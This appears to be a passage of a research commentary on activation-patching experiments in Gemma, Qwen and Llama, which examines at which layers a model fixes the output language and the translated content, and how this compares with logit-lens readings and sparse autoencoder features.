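In six of the pairs, the good direction translates into English and the bad one into another language. For these, Qian and Scherrer compared the patched output with an English reference translation using chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts shared words. The table gives the gain in points over the unpatched output.

| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
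| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Patching before layer 15 gained less than two points with every donor. At layer 16, a state from an unrelated sentence helped as much as one from the right sentence. This is possible because the source sentence is still in the prompt, so the model can translate it once it has switched to English. Between 68% and 94% of outputs switched to English, depending on the pair.

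The matched donor began to outperform the shuffled one at layer 17, with a gain of 36.1 points compared with 31.8. The pairs that share a target language show the same change without any switch of language. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor made it 2.35 points worse. The reported gap between them was 4.43 points, slightly more than these averages imply, up from 0.43 one layer earlier.

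Experiments with sparse autoencoder features support the same boundary. The autoencoder for Gemma rebuilds a typical state using 100 to 150 of its roughly 262,000 features. Qian and Scherrer removed from the matched donor the features that were active only for particular sentences. This improved the English output by 4.60 points at layer 16 but worsened it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and 18.48 at layer 28. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen features did much more harm, so the results depend on which features were removed.

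They repeated the patching with Belebele, a multilingual reading-comprehension test with four options per question, using 943 questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Accuracy without a patch was only 0.10 because they had selected questions that the model got wrong. Random answers would also raise accuracy from that level, so only the rise beyond 0.25 is evidence that the donor supplied the answer.

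"Content" has a narrow meaning in both tasks. In Belebele it is one of four answer letters. In translation, the patch acts only while the model generates the first token, so the state at layer 17 may contain little more than the opening of the sentence. The agreement between the tasks is good evidence of when an answer reaches the final position, but it doesn't show when the model works out what a passage means.

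When the good direction had a target other than English, switches were less common, and most began at layers 22 to 24. At best, patching switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese and 42% from Khmer to Hindi. For closely related languages, it switched only 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

### The same order in two other models

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The differences in the table are in chrF++ points, and the Belebele accuracies come from patching the final layer.

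| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled, at the switch to English | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled, at the content layer | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |
| Belebele accuracy, matched | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
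| Belebele accuracy, shuffled | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Content takes effect one layer after English in all three models, but the boundary is sharpest in Gemma. In Llama, the effect of patching builds gradually from layer 10 to layer 13, and the right content already makes a small difference at layer 13. Qwen's difference of 0.95 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), but this doesn't show that it is zero.

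The table's layers for the specific target language are less certain. They come only from the Nynorsk–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian pairs, in which patching Gemma rarely switched the language. For Llama, these pairs have just 46 and 45 sentences, so its value of 24 could depend on a few outputs. Gemma's value has better support because switches to Chinese and Hindi also mostly began around that depth.

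### Whether English is a default

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default English signal that the model later replaces with the requested language. The patching results don't establish this by themselves, because the donors came from prompts that requested English. They show that such prompts produce an English signal by layer 16, but not that prompts requesting Russian or Chinese do too.

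The early switch may not be specific to English either. The paper attributes it to well-resourced languages in Latin script, apparently including German. In Llama-2, Dumas and colleagues switched the output from Chinese to Italian at layer 12, before the concept took effect, and defaulting to English would not produce "limone". Perhaps several well-resourced Latin-script languages take effect early while other languages take effect late. Repeating the experiment on Llama-2 with Russian or Korean in place of Italian would test this.

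Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, provide better evidence for a default. They studied attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between positions. To find the heads that matter for the output language, they compared prompts whose examples all translated into the right language with prompts whose examples translated into several. They then looked for heads whose output, copied from the first kind of prompt into the second, restored the right next token.

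Switching off 1% of Gemma-3-12B's heads, chosen in this way, left the model unable to write in the target language when it translated out of English. It mixed several languages within a sentence rather than writing only in English. When it translated into English, it still wrote in English, but its translations got worse. Switching off random heads didn't have these effects.

The same study suggests another reason for the late switches. In Gemma-3-4B, the two most important language heads for English-to-French translation are in layers 17 and 24. If the head in layer 24 retrieves the target language from the examples in the prompt, it could overwrite a language that a researcher inserted earlier. The switches would then come late because the model keeps retrieving the language, even if it identified that language much earlier. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same head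 should also undo early switches to English, and most of those persist.

The order of language and content also depends on what counts as content. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched the final token of factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" in XGLM and EuroLLM-9B. The relation ("capital of") took effect first, then the language, then the answer. This result is easier to reconcile with the translation experiment than the paper suggests when it presents the two orders as opposites. In both studies, the answer takes effect after the language. Patching can't show when the model identifies the task in the translation experiment, because both prompts ask for a translation.

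### Comparison with the logit lens

Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to the final-token states of the translation prompts, and some of the resulting curves closely match the patching results. For translation from English into Nynorsk, the total probability of Latin-script tokens stayed near 0.50 up to layer 15, then rose to 0.56 at layer 16, 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. Cyrillic and Chinese characters became much more probable from layer 24. The probabilities of letters that only one of two related languages uses, such as the Norwegian "ø" and the Swedish "ö", also began to diverge at that layer.

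The match is worse for English words. Patching produced English at layer 16, but under the lens, the probability of English-only words was still very low at that layer and didn't peak until layer 22. Some of this delay may come from the measure, because it counted only function words such as "the", and many sentences start with other words. But using the peak of the lens curve to date the English stage would place it after content, which reverses the order found by patching.

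The two methods also used different prompts for English, with the lens curve coming from prompts that asked for Nynorsk and the patched states from prompts that asked for English. The lens therefore tests more directly whether English appears unrequested, although here the English could have come from the source sentence. Applying the lens to the Chinese–Nynorsk prompts that the study already used for patching would remove this ambiguity.

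### Related languages: a clear signal with little effect

For closely related languages, the states contain a clear distinction that patching can barely use. Qian and Scherrer measured it by taking r, the difference between the average final-token states of two translation directions. They then selected the 50 features that best distinguished the directions and calculated how much of r a weighted sum of their directions could reproduce:

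R² = 1 − (squared length of the remainder) / (squared length of r)

An R² of 1 means that the features reproduce r exactly. For Nynorsk–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian, R² was 0.91 to 0.95 at layers 24 and 25. At 0.91, the best combination of features has a cosine of √0.91, or about 0.95, with r. Fifty random directions in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions would on average reproduce about 2% of r's squared length, so having 50 directions to choose from doesn't explain the match.

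The switch to English shows the reverse. The table compares the two cases.

| | Switch to English | Switch to a related language |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15–16 | 24–25 |
| R² with 50 features | 0.48–0.54 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Outputs switched by copying the whole state | 76–97% | 6–7% |
| Outputs switched by editing features | no more than without a patch | no more than by copying the whole state |
| Outputs already in the other language without a patch | 0–5% | 0–3% |

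Adding a single vector switched the model to English, but no set of features that the researchers tried did, which is surprising for anyone who hopes to control a model through its features. This failure doesn't show that no sparse description exists, because their autoencoder may have missed the relevant direction and another could capture it better.

The features' failure in the second column is less informative, since copying the entire state also did almost nothing. However, when the good direction was Russian–English and the bad one Ukrainian–Chinese, copying a state at the same depth switched 76% of outputs to English. A state at this layer and position can therefore still change the output language, but not between two closely related languages.

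The model may still use the distinction despite this null result, because Qian and Scherrer changed only one position at one layer. They note that the signal may act at other positions or through several layers together. The prompt still names the original target language and includes five example translations in that language, and the model can attend to both as it generates each word.

A change to the first token is also less likely to affect the rest of the sentence when the languages are related. Russian and English translations use different alphabets from the first letter, but a sentence can begin with "Han" ("he") in both Nynorsk and Swedish. A patch that favoured Swedish might therefore produce the same first word, and the prompt would then lead the model back to Nynorsk. Patching the state at every new token, along with the language's name and the examples, would be a much stronger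 test.

The direction r may also reflect the prompt's wording more than it reflects a choice of output language. Each translation direction has its own fixed set of five examples, so the average states can differ because of the examples and the language's name. Fifty features could reproduce that difference accurately even if the model selected its words in another way.

Qian and Scherrer trained no language-identity probes, so their results can be compared with probe curves only indirectly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and Lee's probe identified the input language with 99.8% accuracy at layer 1, while patching did not clearly switch the output to English until layer 13. These results measure different things, because the probe identified the language of an ordinary sentence, while the patch changed the language of a translation.

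A direct comparison would need a probe trained to predict the target language from the same final-token states that the researchers patched. The final token is a colon right after the language's name, so the probe would probably succeed within the first few layers. It should also be tested on prompts with new examples, in case it had only learned to recognise the fixed ones. If it still succeeded, the output language would be decodable about ten layers before patching the final token could change it.
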